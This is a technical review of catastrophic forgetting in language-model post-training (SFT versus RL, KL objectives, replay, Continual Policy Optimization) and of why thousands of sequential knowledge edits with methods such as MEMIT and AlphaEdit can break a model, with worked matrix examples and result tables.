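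The proof extends to RL under idealised conditions, in which each round fits the filtered answers completely. With ordinary gradient steps, however, in a model that stores one adjustable score per answer, each correct answer's score rises in proportion to how often the model already gives it, so A becomes steadily more likely relative to B. After very long training the model would give only A, with a divergence of $\log(1/0.4)\approx0.92$. That is still well below the demonstrator's 2.30, but the model would no longer give B, a correct answer it used to give.

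The theorem also differs from the experiments in that it uses the divergence with the new model first, whereas the best predictor of forgetting was the divergence with the original model first. The two predicted forgetting almost equally well in the toy task, but in this example the divergence with the original first is infinite for any model that never answers C.

The same reasoning suggests that the effect of SFT should depend on the source of the demonstrations. In *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning* (2026), a Qwen model and a Gemma model were both trained on answers from a larger Qwen model, and the Gemma model forgot abilities across a much broader range of tests. Correct demonstrations can also cause forgetting through their style. *Learning Style, Forgetting Semantics* (2026) shows mathematically that fitting a simple classifier to a demonstrator's preferred wording shifts its boundary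 between right and wrong answers on earlier tasks.

One result in *Retaining by Doing* (2025) fits the theory poorly. The paper also attributes RL's advantage to on-policy data, but it found severe forgetting after SFT on correct answers written by the initial model, which should be the safest target. Perhaps the model learned the particular answers in a fixed dataset instead of the distribution they came from. Generating new answers at the start of each pass through the data reduced the forgetting and took less computation than generating them at every step.

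### When forward and reverse KL keep old behaviour

Researchers often describe SFT as minimising forward KL, $\mathrm{KL}(\text{target} \,\|\, \text{model})$, and RL with a KL penalty as minimising reverse KL, $\mathrm{KL}(\text{model} \,\|\, \text{target})$. Balasubramanian and Kasiviswanathan (2026), in *A Quantitative Characterization of Forgetting in Post-Training*, used a deliberately simple setup to work out what each objective preserves. Their model has an old behaviour and a new one, which never produce the same output. It already performs both perfectly, and training changes only the share $\beta$ of outputs that come from the old behaviour.

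SFT on new data alone has the loss

$$\mathrm{KL}(\text{new data}\,\|\,\text{model})=\log\frac{1}{1-\beta}$$

The loss is lowest at $\beta=0$. Any probability the model assigns to the old behaviour is unavailable for the new data, so training removes the old behaviour even though the model had learned it perfectly.

For reverse KL, the researchers use a target that keeps a share $\alpha$ of the old behaviour. The loss is then

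$$\beta\log\frac{\beta}{\alpha}+(1-\beta)\log\frac{1-\beta}{1-\alpha}$$

which is lowest at $\beta=\alpha$. But this comparison changes two things at once, because the reverse-KL target contains the old behaviour and the SFT data do not. Their formulas also give the loss for forward KL with the mixed target. With $\alpha=0.5$, the losses are:

| Old behaviour's share $\beta$ | Forward KL, new data only | Forward KL, half old and half new | Reverse KL, half old and half new |
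|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.69 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.1 | 0.11 | 0.51 | 0.37 |
| 0.01 | 0.01 | 1.61 | 0.64 |
| 0 | 0 | infinite | 0.69 |

With the mixed target, forward and reverse KL both keep half of the old behaviour, though forward KL penalises losing it more heavily. If the target contained only new behaviour, reverse KL would discard the old behaviour too. In this model, whether the old behaviour survives depends on what the target contains.

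This also explains why replay works differently in the two cases. In SFT, adding old examples as a share $\lambda$ of the data moves the best $\beta$ from zero to $\lambda$. With reverse KL, the target already includes the old behaviour, but a model that rarely produces it may go many batches without an example, so replay supplies them.

Training can also distort the old behaviour without reducing its share. Balasubramanian and Kasiviswanathan prove that if the old behaviour is already correct and its outputs overlap a little with those of the new one, reverse KL disturbs the old behaviour only through outputs that could belong to either. When each behaviour's outputs follow a bell curve, this disturbance shrinks exponentially as the curves move further apart.

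The model is most relevant when both behaviours compete to answer the same prompt, such as replying in English or in Spanish. A language model can usually tell an old task from a new one by the prompt, so learning chemistry need not take probability away from coding. The analysis also assumes that RL has a target that includes the old behaviour. Shenfeld and colleagues used no KL penalty, so any such protection of the old behaviour in their experiments had to come from the starting point and the sampling. For one recent RL method, Balasubramanian and Kasiviswanathan found that the old behaviour can still disappear if the penalty tying the model to its original version is too weak.

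### Separating on-policy data from the learning rate

SFT and RL differ in their data, their objective and often their learning rate, so comparing them cannot show which difference matters. In *On-Policy or Off-Policy Learning?*, Piskorz, Berthon and van der Schaar (2026) varied these separately in distillation, where a student model learns to match a teacher's probabilities for each next token. They trained Llama students with 1 billion weights on medical, scientific and arithmetic problems. Either the teacher or the student wrote the answers, and the loss was either forward or reverse KL.

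At a learning rate of 0.00001, the average score on seven unrelated tests changed by at most 1.3 points. At 0.00005, it fell by 11.2 to 14.0 points. The source of the training answers made little difference. In a finer sweep of learning rates on the arithmetic task, training on the teacher's answers even caused slightly less forgetting in nearly every comparison.

Students could forget less without doing worse on the new tasks. With forward KL, average accuracy on those tasks was 71% to 73% at both learning rates. With reverse KL, it ranged from 35% to 72% and was usually higher when the student trained on its own answers (on-policy data). On-policy data also helped on a harder version of the arithmetic task that the students had not trained on, but it did not protect against forgetting.

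A lower learning rate usually keeps a model closer to the original, so these results are compatible with the idea that KL divergence predicts forgetting. They conflict with the idea that a model needs on-policy data to stay close. They don't settle the comparison with RL, though, because distillation gives feedback on every token, while the RL methods in these studies score a whole answer. The student models were also small, with at most 1.5 billion weights.

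Joshi, Srebro and Malach (2026), in *Tune for Retention, Not Just Gain*, tested ordinary SFT more directly. They fine-tuned a Qwen2.5 model with 7 billion weights on tool use with two different settings. The model trained with a lower learning rate and smaller batches scored only 1.03 points lower on tool use but 9.27 points higher on old abilities. They also repeated the experiment from *Retaining by Doing* in which SFT caused the most forgetting, training a Llama model to answer exam questions. With better settings, SFT matched GRPO on the new task and lost essentially none of the old abilities.

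SFT gained 34.6 points on chemistry questions from the same dataset Shenfeld and colleagues used, and lost 1.4 points on the old tests. This is hard to reconcile with the earlier study, which also tried many settings for each method. The models differed in size, and the demonstrations may have differed too, but neither study shows which difference matters.

Joshi and colleagues also found a case where on-policy data helped. In self-distillation fine-tuning (SDFT), a slowly updated copy of the model is given the example answer and acts as the teacher. The model being trained writes its own answer without the example, and training moves its next-token probabilities towards the teacher's. On bar exam questions, SDFT gained 26.7 points and lost 5.4 to forgetting, while SFT gained 23.3 and lost 9.9. When they allowed a loss of at most 3 points, SDFT gained 18.5 and SFT gained 7.3. SDFT also worked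 across a wider range of learning rates, although it too could forget badly at high ones.

*On-Policy Adaptation Mitigates Hyperparameter-Sensitive Forgetting in Vision-Language Models* reports a similar pattern for RL. Vision-language models trained with GRPO forgot little at any of the learning rates and training lengths tested, while the amount they forgot with SFT depended heavily on these settings. A developer who cannot test many settings would therefore be safer with GRPO, at least for the simple image-recognition tasks in that study.

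On-policy data does not prevent forgetting in every method, however. Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Denser ≠ Better*, studied SDPO, a relative of SDFT in which the teacher also sees feedback on the student's answers. They trained a model on mathematics, science, tool use and coding in turn. With a fixed teacher, accuracy on competition mathematics rose from 33% to 56% after the first stage, compared with 45% for GRPO, but fell to 34% by the end. Accuracy on tool use ended at 10%, down from 49% before any training. With a teacher that moved 5% of the way towards the student at every step, the model collapsed after the third stage. The model trained with GRPO finished above the original model in every category.

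Wang and colleagues attribute the damage to the density of the feedback. SDPO trains the model on every token, so it also reinforces the teacher's formatting habits and mistakes. If the teacher is updated during training, it then copies these back from the student. *Reinforcement Learning via Self-Distillation* (2026), which introduced SDPO, reported a better trade-off than GRPO's after training on a single coding task. Both results can be correct, because errors that are tolerable after one task may build up over four.

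### Newer tasks and the divergence on old ones

If the benchmarks resemble material that a model saw in pretraining, RL may seem to cause less forgetting than it does. Luo and colleagues therefore built MRCL, a sequence of five image-and-text tasks covering medical questions, navigation, mathematics, puzzles and financial charts. They chose datasets released between May and October 2025 on which the original model scored poorly and gave low probability to the correct answers. They trained a Qwen3-VL model with 4 billion weights on the tasks in order, then compared its average accuracy on the tasks, each measured just after the model trained on it, with its average at the end.

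| Method | Just after each task | After all five | Drop in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| SFT | 62.77 | 40.30 | 22.47 |
| GSPO (a variant of GRPO) | 70.07 | 55.93 | 14.14 |
| GRPO | 59.34 | 48.46 | 10.88 |
| GRPO with a KL penalty on the new task | 58.67 | 52.15 | 6.52 |
| Continual Policy Optimization | 69.73 | 67.32 | 2.41 |

RL caused a lot of forgetting, although SFT caused more. After training on all five tasks with GRPO, the model's accuracy on navigation was 15%, below the untrained model's 21%. The average drops in accuracy include the final task, which no later training could affect, so the average drop over the other four tasks is a quarter larger.

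Forgetting under RL also varies by task. *CFA* (2026) trained models on single tasks from the same collection and recorded the largest drop on any other benchmark. For a model with 4 billion weights, that drop was about 1% to 2% after training on navigation but 25% to 39% after training on medical questions or puzzles. Model size alone doesn't predict the loss, since a smaller model and a larger one both lost much more than the 4-billion-weight model after navigation training.

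Luo and colleagues blame the usual KL penalty, which covers only the new task. Their bound for old tasks, $B\sqrt{HD/2}$, follows in three steps:

1. The average reward can change by at most its range $B$ times the total variation between the old and new answer distributions.
2. Pinsker's inequality, a standard result, limits that total variation to $\sqrt{K/2}$, where $K$ is the KL divergence for whole answers.
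3. The divergence for a whole answer is the sum over its tokens, so $K=HD$ for answers of $H$ tokens with a mean divergence of $D$ per token.

None of these steps holds when the divergence is measured on a new task. Suppose the new task's outputs have a Fisher information of 1 for each of two weights, while the old task's outputs have 100 for the first weight and 1 for the second. Changing either weight by 0.1 produces a divergence of 0.005 on the new task. On the old task, the same change produces a divergence of 0.5 for the first weight and 0.005 for the second. Shenfeld and colleagues' predictor of forgetting, the new-task divergence, would be the same for both changes.

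New-task KL can still predict forgetting well when training tends to move a model in similar directions, as it may have done in those runs. A developer can also measure it without any old data. But its link to forgetting is a correlation, which may not hold when the tasks or methods change.

The bound sets only a maximum, so a small divergence on the old task guarantees little forgetting, but a large one may only mean that the model has switched to different correct answers. In *Mechanistic origins of catastrophic forgetting*, Rojas Nunez, Sawant and colleagues (2026) compared RL and SFT versions of a Qwen2.5 model with 3 billion weights. The RL version had moved further from the original on the old tests, yet it kept more of its old abilities. It also kept using 68% of the attention heads (the parts that move information between tokens) that the original had relied on for the science questions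 used in training, compared with 52% for SFT. However, they applied RL to the model that had already gone through SFT, so this was not a comparison of two separate methods.

*Post-Training is About States, Not Tokens* (Nie, 2026) likewise found that two models forgot different amounts after drifting almost equally far from the original. The first was trained with deliberately harsh SFT, which damaged it. The second wrote partial answers and learned from the damaged model's continuations of them. Measured by the words in their outputs, the models drifted by 0.01093 and 0.01092, but the first kept 83% of its score on two old tests and the second kept 95%. The experiment was small, using a model with 0.6 billion weights, and a measure based on words can miss changes in meaning. In the same study, gentle SFT improved mathematics more than RL did and caused no measurable forgetting.

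Luo and colleagues propose Continual Policy Optimization (CPO) to limit the divergence on old tasks without storing old data. After each task, CPO adds the weights that moved most to a protected set. During later tasks, it penalises the absolute change in those weights. Luo and colleagues reason that RL moves a weight further when outputs are more sensitive to it, so movement can stand in for Fisher information. CPO therefore avoids the separate importance calculation that elastic weight consolidation needs.

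Both parts of the method mattered. Protecting the same number of randomly chosen weights gave a final accuracy of 56.2%, hardly better than GSPO alone. Penalising the squared change in weights gave 57.4%, compared with 67.3% for the absolute change. A squared penalty barely resists small changes, which can add up across many weights. On 11 other benchmarks, the CPO model averaged 64.3%, compared with 59.5% for the original model, but its score on one test of real-world images fell from 68% to 49%.

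These results are stronger evidence for CPO than its derivation is. The derivation assumes that updates are proportional to gradients, but Adam removes much of the difference between large and small gradients. CPO also starts with an empty protected set, so during the first task it does not protect what the model learned in pretraining.

### Forgetting within a single RL run

RL can cause forgetting even when the developer never changes the task. Shen and colleagues call this endogenous forgetting, because it comes from changes in the data the model generates for itself. As the model improves, its answers change. The questions it learns from also change, because under GRPO a model learns only from questions it gets right on some attempts and wrong on others.

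To isolate the effect of this shifting data, they saved the answers with above-average scores from GRPO runs and used them for SFT. One copy of the original model saw the answers in the order in which RL had produced them, and another saw the same answers shuffled. For a Llama 3.2 model with 3 billion weights trained on coding, the results were:

| | Original order | Shuffled |
|---|---|---|
| Attained gain (points) | 41.8 | 37.5 |
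| Unrecovered loss (points) | 12.4 | 4.3 |
| Final pass@1 | 53.2% | 57.0% |
| Final pass@64 | 71.2% | 77.6% |

The original order produced higher peaks on individual questions, but the model lost more of those gains by the end. Unrecovered loss was higher with the original order in all six combinations of model and task. Final pass@1 was lower in only four, so the extra learning sometimes made up for the forgetting. Similar forgetting occurred when the researchers kept the questions that the model always answered correctly in training, which suggests that the loss of easy questions was not the only cause.

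Within an RL run, a model can lose an ability permanently. If it solves a problem 5% of the time, a group of 16 answers has a 56% chance of including at least one that is correct. If later updates reduce the success rate to 0.1%, that chance falls to 1.6%, and the model almost never gets an example that could restore the ability. Rare words disappear in much the same way when models train repeatedly on generated text, although in RL the loss happens within one model.

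Shuffling is impossible in real RL because the model hasn't generated the later answers yet. Shen and colleagues instead stored successful answers and added an SFT loss on them, with a weight of 0.1, to the RL objective. They replayed questions more often if they had recently been hard for the model, and waited before repeating the same question.

| Model and task | Unrecovered loss, without → with replay | Pass@1 | Pass@64 |
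|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 8B, mathematics | 17.5 → 4.5 | 34.4% → 41.3% | 68.8% → 75.5% |
| Llama 3.2 3B, coding | 9.1 → 6.6 | 60.5% → 59.6% | 69.8% → 77.9% |
| Qwen2.5 3B, number puzzles | 0.2 → 1.7 | 31.8% → 58.6% | 31.8% → 59.4% |

Replay raised pass@64 in all eight settings and reduced unrecovered loss in seven. The exception was the number puzzles, where the model trained with ordinary RL soon stopped learning and so had little to lose. Its pass@1 and pass@64 were both 31.8%, which means it solved each puzzle either every time or never, so further sampling gave it nothing new to learn from.

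A KL penalty towards the original model is a less suitable remedy. It can reduce forgetting, but it also pulls the model back towards a version that lacked the abilities gained during RL. In the mathematics experiments, ordinary RL collapsed at a learning rate of 0.000003, and the penalty didn't reliably prevent this. Replay kept training stable at twice that rate. Even 0.000003 is less than a third of the lower rate in Piskorz and colleagues' distillation experiments. Learning rates are hard to compare across methods, but RL's reputation for forgetting little may come partly from the small steps it needs to work at all.

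### What the comparisons jointly support

RL usually forgets less than SFT in direct comparisons. Shenfeld and colleagues found this on all their tasks, and *Retaining by Doing* found it for Llama and Qwen models on three kinds of task. RL also forgot less on MRCL, though it still forgot a lot. However, SFT can come close to RL when the learning rate is low or the demonstrations resemble what the model would have written, and on-policy methods can fail badly over a series of tasks.

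The most plausible explanation is that RL tends to make small changes in favour of answers the model already gives. This limits the damage in most cases but doesn't guarantee that any particular ability survives. Tests of the old abilities are therefore still necessary, even if the training data was on-policy or the model diverged little from the original on the new task.

The size of RL's remaining advantage is uncertain because no one has yet compared carefully tuned versions of SFT and RL on unfamiliar tasks. Joshi and colleagues trained a model with SFT on chemistry, tool use and the bar exam in turn without catastrophic forgetting, but they did not run RL on the same sequence. Luo and colleagues compared SFT and RL on harder tasks, but did not report choosing the SFT settings to limit forgetting.

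Finding training settings that preserve old abilities need not take much compute. Joshi and colleagues found that three tests, covering general knowledge, mathematics and the refusal of harmful prompts, led to the same choice of settings as their full set of nine. A simple search that lowered the learning rate whenever old abilities fell by more than 2 points tried only 4 of the 21 possible settings for SFT. It found the best setting for chemistry and tool use, and came within 3 points of the best combined score on the bar exam.

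## Why thousands of direct weight edits can break a model

A single weight edit usually does little harm, but after hundreds or thousands of edits in a row, many models lose both the edited facts and the ability to handle ordinary language. Editing researchers often call this model collapse, a term also used for a different problem, the degradation of models trained on generated text.

How the edits are made matters more than how many facts they change. Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Sequential Locate-Then-Edit*, made 10,000 edits to a Llama 3 model with 8 billion weights. The model still worked when they calculated all the edits together. When they applied the edits one at a time with either of two standard methods, MEMIT or AlphaEdit, the model failed after about 2,000 edits.

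### How one edit works

Each layer of a language model contains a feed-forward network, which transforms the model's internal activity at each token separately. The second weight matrix of this network, $W$, works roughly like a lookup table. It receives a list of numbers called the key, $k$, and turns it into another list called the value, $v=Wk$, which later layers use to produce the answer. To change where the model places Watts Humphrey, a locate-then-edit program takes three steps:

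1. Run the model on a prompt such as "Watts Humphrey works at" and record the key at the last token of the name.
2. Search by gradient descent for a value that would make the new answer likely.
3. Change $W$ so that it maps the key to the new value, while changing its outputs for other keys as little as possible.

Meng, Bau and colleagues introduced this approach in 2022 with ROME, which edits one fact at a time and requires $W$ to produce the new value exactly. Their next method, MEMIT (2023), can make thousands of edits in one calculation and allows small errors in the new values to limit damage elsewhere. In 2025, Fang, Jiang and colleagues introduced AlphaEdit, which changes $W$ only in directions where the keys of preserved knowledge have almost no component.

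All three methods minimise versions of the same quantity. If $\Delta$ is the change to the original matrix $W_0$, MEMIT minimises

$$\|(W_0+\Delta)K-V\|^2+\lambda\,\|\Delta K_0\|^2$$

The columns of $K$ are the new keys and those of $V$ are the new values. The columns of $K_0$ are keys sampled from ordinary text, which stand in for everything the model should keep. The first term measures errors on the new facts and the second measures disturbance to the old ones, with $\lambda$ setting the balance, much as in replay. This is a regularised least-squares problem, so no gradient descent is necessary for step 3. Setting the derivative to zero gives

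$$\Delta=RK^{\mathsf T}\left(KK^{\mathsf T}+\lambda K_0K_0^{\mathsf T}\right)^{-1},\qquad R=V-W_0K$$

where $R$, the residual, is the gap between the wanted and current outputs.

For a small example, let $W_0$ be the 2-by-2 identity matrix, which returns every key unchanged. The new key is $(1,0)$ and the wanted output is $(1,1)$, so the residual is $(0,1)$. If $\lambda K_0K_0^{\mathsf T}$ is also the identity, the update is

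$$\Delta=\begin{pmatrix}0\\1\end{pmatrix}\begin{pmatrix}1&0\end{pmatrix}\begin{pmatrix}2&0\\0&1\end{pmatrix}^{-1}=\begin{pmatrix}0&0\\0.5&0\end{pmatrix}$$

The output for the key becomes $(1,\,0.5)$, so the edit makes half of the wanted correction. If the lower-left entry changes by $x$, the squared error on the new fact is $(1-x)^2$ and the penalty for disturbing old facts is $x^2$. Their sum is lowest at $x=0.5$.

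Giving the new fact much more weight than the old ones would push $x$ to 1, which is ROME's exact edit. Giving the old facts much more weight leads to AlphaEdit. In this example, AlphaEdit couldn't change anything, because the preserved keys span both directions. If the only preserved key were $(0,1)$, AlphaEdit could make almost the whole correction without changing the output for that key.

Such an edit requires a larger weight change when the new key overlaps with preserved keys. If $(0,1)$ is still protected, the edit can use only the first component of a new key $(0.6,\,0.8)$, so the lower-left entry would have to change by $1/0.6 \approx 1.67$ to shift the output by 1. *Editing Large Language Models with Geometry-Aware Regularization* (2026) proves that edits succeed more fully when more of the key lies in directions the method is allowed to change.

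### Two edits with overlapping keys

Now add a second edit to the identity-matrix example. Its key is $(1,1)$, for which the original output is $(1,1)$, and the developer wants $(1,0)$. The two edits affect only the second number of each output:

| | Key $(1,0)$ | Key $(1,1)$ |
|---|---|---|
| Wanted | 1 | 0 |
| Original model | 0 | 1 |
| After the first edit | 0.5 | 1.5 |
| After the second edit, in sequence | 0 | 0.5 |
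| Both edits calculated together | 0.2 | 0.6 |

Because the keys overlap, the first edit moves the output for the second key the wrong way, from 1 to 1.5. The second edit must then correct a residual of −1.5, so it subtracts 0.5 from both entries in the lower row of $W$, which completely erases the first edit. The joint calculation keeps part of both edits, and its total of errors and disturbance is 1.4, compared with 1.5 for the sequential edits.

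Developers usually can't make all their edits together, because facts change at different times. Liu, Liu and colleagues show how to reach the joint solution anyway. Let $\Delta_j$ be the total change after $j$ edits. For the next key $k$ and its residual $r$, measured against the original weights, the update with equal weight on every new fact is

$$\Delta_{j+1}=\Delta_j+\left(r-\Delta_jk\right)k^{\mathsf T}A_{j+1}^{-1},\qquad A_{j+1}=A_j+kk^{\mathsf T}$$

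The matrix $A$ starts as $\lambda K_0K_0^{\mathsf T}$ and accumulates every edited key, so later changes along those directions become smaller. The term $\Delta_jk$ is the change that earlier edits have already made to the output for the new key. In the example, $r$ is −1 and $\Delta_1k$ is 0.5 in the second number. Their difference, −1.5, times $k^{\mathsf T}A_2^{-1}=(0.2,\,0.4)$ gives a change of $(-0.3,\,-0.6)$. Adding the first edit's $(0.5,\,0)$ gives a total of $(0.2,\,-0.6)$, which is exactly the joint solution.

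They call this batch-equivalent editing. It has the same form as recursive least squares, a standard way to update a regression as new data arrive. It doesn't require a growing archive of edits because $A$ stays the same size, about 0.8 gigabytes for each edited layer of the Llama model.

### Linear, logarithmic and constant bounds

Liu, Liu and colleagues also derived limits on how large the edited matrix can become, measured by its norm (the square root of the sum of its squared entries). The limits depend on how a method treats earlier edits:

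| Type of editing | Treatment of earlier edits | Upper bound on growth after $t$ edits |
|---|---|---|
| History-agnostic | Ignores them | Proportional to $t$ |
| History-regularised | Adds their keys to $A$ | Proportional to $1+\log t$ |
| Batch-equivalent | Adds their keys to $A$ and subtracts $\Delta_jk$ | Constant |

The proofs assume that keys and residuals never exceed a fixed size, and that the keys are varied enough to cover every direction. Each step of history-agnostic editing then has a fixed maximum size, so the total change after $t$ steps can be up to $t$ times that maximum. With history regularisation, $A$ grows in proportion to the number of edits, so the size of step $s$ is at most proportional to $1/s$, and the total grows at most like $\log t$. In the joint solution, the combined sizes of the residuals and of the keys each grow at most like $\sqrt t$, while the inverse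 of $A$ shrinks like $1/t$, so the product of the three stays bounded.

A case with a single weight shows the difference. Suppose that every key is 1, the preserved-key term is 1, and every residual is 1. The weight then changes by the following total:

| Edits | History-agnostic | History-regularised | Batch-equivalent |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 100 | 50 | 4.2 | 0.99 |
| 10,000 | 5,000 | 8.8 | 1.00 |

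This example proves that the bounds cannot be tighter in general, but it overstates how much weights must grow over an ordinary sequence of edits. In the first two methods, every edit uses the full requested correction, regardless of what earlier edits achieved. If a history-agnostic method instead used the remaining distance to a fixed target, each edit would halve that distance and the weight would converge to the target. Real sequences fall between these cases because each new fact has its own key and target.

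Several popular add-ons shrink or filter each update after another method has calculated it, but they keep that method's growth rate. When Liu, Liu and colleagues added four of them to history-agnostic AlphaEdit, the model lasted only a few hundred edits longer, whereas history regularisation kept it working for thousands.

### What 10,000 edits did to Qwen3

The main experiments applied one edit per step and measured success (also called reliability), generality (on reworded prompts) and locality (on unrelated prompts). An answer counted only if it was the model's most probable one.

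Liu, Liu and colleagues used two standard benchmarks. CounterFact replaces true facts with false ones, which makes it easy to tell whether an edit worked. ZsRE consists of questions and answers. For a Qwen3 model with 8 billion weights and the batch-equivalent form of MEMIT, the results in per cent were:

| | 1,000 edits | 5,000 edits | 10,000 edits |
|---|---|---|---|
| CounterFact success | 98.8 | 95.7 | 91.3 |
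| CounterFact generality | 54.4 | 51.6 | 49.0 |
| CounterFact locality | 11.3 | 9.9 | 8.8 |
| MMLU after CounterFact edits | 72.5 | 72.5 | 70.5 |
| ZsRE success | 94.8 | 93.4 | 90.9 |
| ZsRE generality | 89.1 | 86.7 | 84.5 |
| ZsRE locality | 38.2 | 37.8 | 37.2 |

The model did not collapse. Its MMLU score fell by two points, and its scores on three language tests changed by at most three points. These scores are all multiples of 0.5, which suggests that each test had about 200 questions, so the MMLU drop may represent only four questions. Tests this small are enough to rule out a collapse, but they could miss the loss of rarer knowledge.

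The edits generalized poorly to reworded prompts from the start. On CounterFact, the model gave the new answer to only about half of these prompts, even when almost every edit had succeeded on its original wording.

How these methods choose the key may explain part of this. *Factual Access States in Diffusion Language Models* (Guo, Mao and Guo, 2026) notes that an ordinary language model processes text from left to right, so its activity at the subject cannot depend on the words that follow. The key therefore represents only the subject and the text before it. A rewording that changes the earlier text can produce a different key, and a reversed question, such as "Who works at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology?", doesn't contain the subject. In the paper's comparison, published editing methods for ordinary models raised accuracy on reversed questions by less than three percentage points.

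Guo and colleagues got better results in diffusion language models, which fill in masked words using the text on both sides. For each edit, they averaged the keys from many partly masked versions of one statement, including some with the subject hidden. In one 8-billion-weight model, accuracy on reversed questions rose from 22.4% to 63.2%. But the gain depends partly on attention in both directions, so it may not carry over to ordinary models.

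The locality scores, at about 10%, look worse than the generality scores, but unedited models also score far below 100% on this benchmark, so editing did not cause the whole shortfall. *Energy-Regularized Sequential Model Editing on Hyperspheres* (Liu, Gu and colleagues, 2025) reports 18.1% for an unedited Llama 3 model and 15.1% for an unedited Qwen2.5 model. The published table for Qwen3 gives no score before editing, so the total loss is unclear. Between 1,000 and 10,000 edits, locality fell by about a fifth, a larger relative loss than on MMLU.

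The edited weights were also still growing. In the first of the five edited layers, the norm rose from 170 after 1,000 CounterFact edits to 212 after 10,000. Growth slowed from 7 over the second thousand edits to 3 over the last thousand. The slowdown is compatible with a constant upper bound, but the experiment was too short to show where the norm would settle.

### When the match with joint editing fails

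The equivalence holds only with exact arithmetic. The fastest version updates the inverse of $A$ and the edited weights recursively, so rounding errors carry over from one edit to the next. After 10,000 CounterFact edits on Qwen3, its success rate was 81.2%, compared with 91.3% for the joint calculation. A version that recalculated the total change from the original weights at every step matched the joint result. Liu, Liu and colleagues report that their method made 10,000 edits to a Llama model in 9 hours, compared with 16 hours for MEMIT, but they timed the fastest version, which loses accuracy.

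The proof also requires keys and residuals to stay fixed throughout the sequence of edits. A developer can keep them fixed by computing them from a saved copy of the original model, and by editing a single layer or treating several layers independently. The Qwen3 experiments edited five layers independently. Standard MEMIT instead spreads each edit across several connected layers. Changing an early layer alters the keys that reach later ones, so the stored information about previous edits becomes outdated.

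In a test of this connected version on CounterFact, joint editing had a success rate of 92.1%. Sequential editing scored 89.7% with target values from the original model and 93.8% with target values from the current one. On ZsRE, sequential editing with current-model targets scored 98.3%, compared with 91.3% for joint editing. The joint solution is the best one for its stated objective and fixed targets, but sequential editing can work better in practice when it updates its targets as the model changes.

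### How weight growth accelerates

Near collapse, weights grow much faster than the linear bound would suggest. The bound assumes residuals of limited size, but editing programs often compute residuals from a model that earlier edits have already changed. Liu, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Norm Anchors Make Model Edits Last*, describe the resulting feedback. For an exact edit in the simplest setting,

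$$\|W_n\|^2=\|W_{n-1}\|^2+\frac{\|v_{\text{new}}\|^2-\|v_{\text{old}}\|^2}{\|k\|^2}$$

The norm of the matrix $W$ grows whenever the new value is longer than the old one. During sequential editing, the researchers found that the squared lengths of both values grew with the squared norm of $W$, but the new values' squared lengths grew faster. Each edit therefore multiplies the squared norm by a roughly constant factor above 1. If the factor were 1.001, the squared norm would be 2.7 times its original size after 1,000 edits and about 22,000 times after 10,000.

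One remedy rescales every new value to the typical length of such values in the original model. With this rescaling, a Llama 3 model scored 98.0% on edit success after all 20,877 CounterFact edits, made one at a time, compared with 51.0% for ordinary MEMIT. These scores are on a different scale from those for Qwen3. Collapsed models still score about 50%, probably because the test only compares the probabilities of the old and new answers. Locality, which measures whether neighbouring facts are preserved, fell on the same scale from 89.8% before editing to 60.4% afterwards, so the rescaling kept edits working but did not protect most of the neighbouring facts.

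Growth in the norm of the edited weights can also make an edit look more successful than it should. In *Lifelong Sequential Knowledge Editing without Model Degradation*, Gupta, Prateepamornkul and colleagues (2025) found that a larger norm gives the edited layer more influence over the model's output, which makes the model more likely to give the new answer. They also found that standard methods overfit the edited facts. Their method, ENCORE, stops the search for each new value early and limits the norm's growth. With it, they made 10,000 sequential edits without reducing performance on other tasks.

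Earlier edits can even help later ones. Ma, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *More Edits, More Stable*, studied methods that calculate edits from gradients and rescale those gradients using a running mean and standard deviation. Performance collapsed without the rescaling. When the methods included it, the second half of an edit sequence succeeded more often if the researchers had applied the first half than if they had skipped it.

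Ma and colleagues explain that each batch improves the estimates of the mean and spread, which keeps later updates small and close to perpendicular to one another. Their method therefore makes some practice edits before the real ones. The proof assumes that the gradients drift less and less as editing continues, but they could check this assumption only indirectly. Still, the result shows that a model doesn't have to get worse with every edit.

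### A stable norm is not enough

A developer can keep the norm of a weight matrix $W$ from growing by multiplying $W$ by an orthogonal matrix $R$ instead of adding to it. *Multiplicative Orthogonal Sequential Editing for Language Models* (Xu, Ma and colleagues, 2026) calls this method MOSE. Multiplying by $R$ can rotate or reflect vectors but never changes their lengths, so $RW$ has the same norm as $W$. It also has the same condition number, which is the ratio between the most and least that the matrix stretches any input.

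In the identity-matrix example, the new key $(1,0)$ has length 1, so no rotation can turn it into the wanted $(1,1)$, which is longer. The best compromise between this edit and the preserved keys is a rotation of 18 degrees, which gives $(0.95,\,0.32)$. The same rotation moves the output for the unrelated key $(0,1)$ to $(-0.32,\,0.95)$. It preserves the norm but changes every output. A random rotation would also preserve the norm but would scramble the layer's outputs, so MOSE depends on choosing rotations that change the outputs for the preserved keys as little as possible.

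In the published tests, the method had a success rate of 98.9% after 4,000 single edits to a Llama 3 model on CounterFact, compared with 90.2% for AlphaEdit. Its locality was 89.7%, compared with 78.3% for AlphaEdit. Each edit took about as long as one with AlphaEdit.

### Damage to the dominant directions

If size alone can't explain the damage, the direction of the changes must matter too. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Spectral Characterization and Mitigation of Sequential Knowledge Editing Collapse*, examined this with singular value decomposition, which splits a matrix into simple parts:

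$$W=\sum_i\sigma_i\,u_iv_i^{\mathsf T}$$

Each part takes the input's component along the direction $v_i$, multiplies it by the singular value $\sigma_i$, and outputs the result along $u_i$. The parts with the largest singular values are the dominant ones.

Zhang, Zhang and colleagues first rebuilt the matrices of a Llama 3 model from only their most dominant components, which accounted for 5% of the sum of the singular values. The model kept about 62.6% of its original performance on four language tests. Some of that may be luck, since guessing is right about half the time when a question has only two possible answers.

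A second experiment gives better evidence that these directions matter. The researchers divided the parts into ten groups and added random changes of equal size to each group in turn. Changes to the dominant directions sharply reduced performance, while changes to the weakest barely affected it. This pattern resembles the uneven sensitivity that Fisher information measures.

They then used MEMIT to make 2,000 edits in rounds of 100. Performance held up for about ten rounds, then fell, and was almost gone by the twentieth. The dominant directions gradually turned until they were nearly perpendicular to the original ones. A small example shows how minor edits can add up. In the matrix $\mathrm{diag}(10,\,1)$, the dominant output direction is $(1,0)$. Adding 0.5 to the lower-left entry twenty times turns this direction by about 45 degrees.

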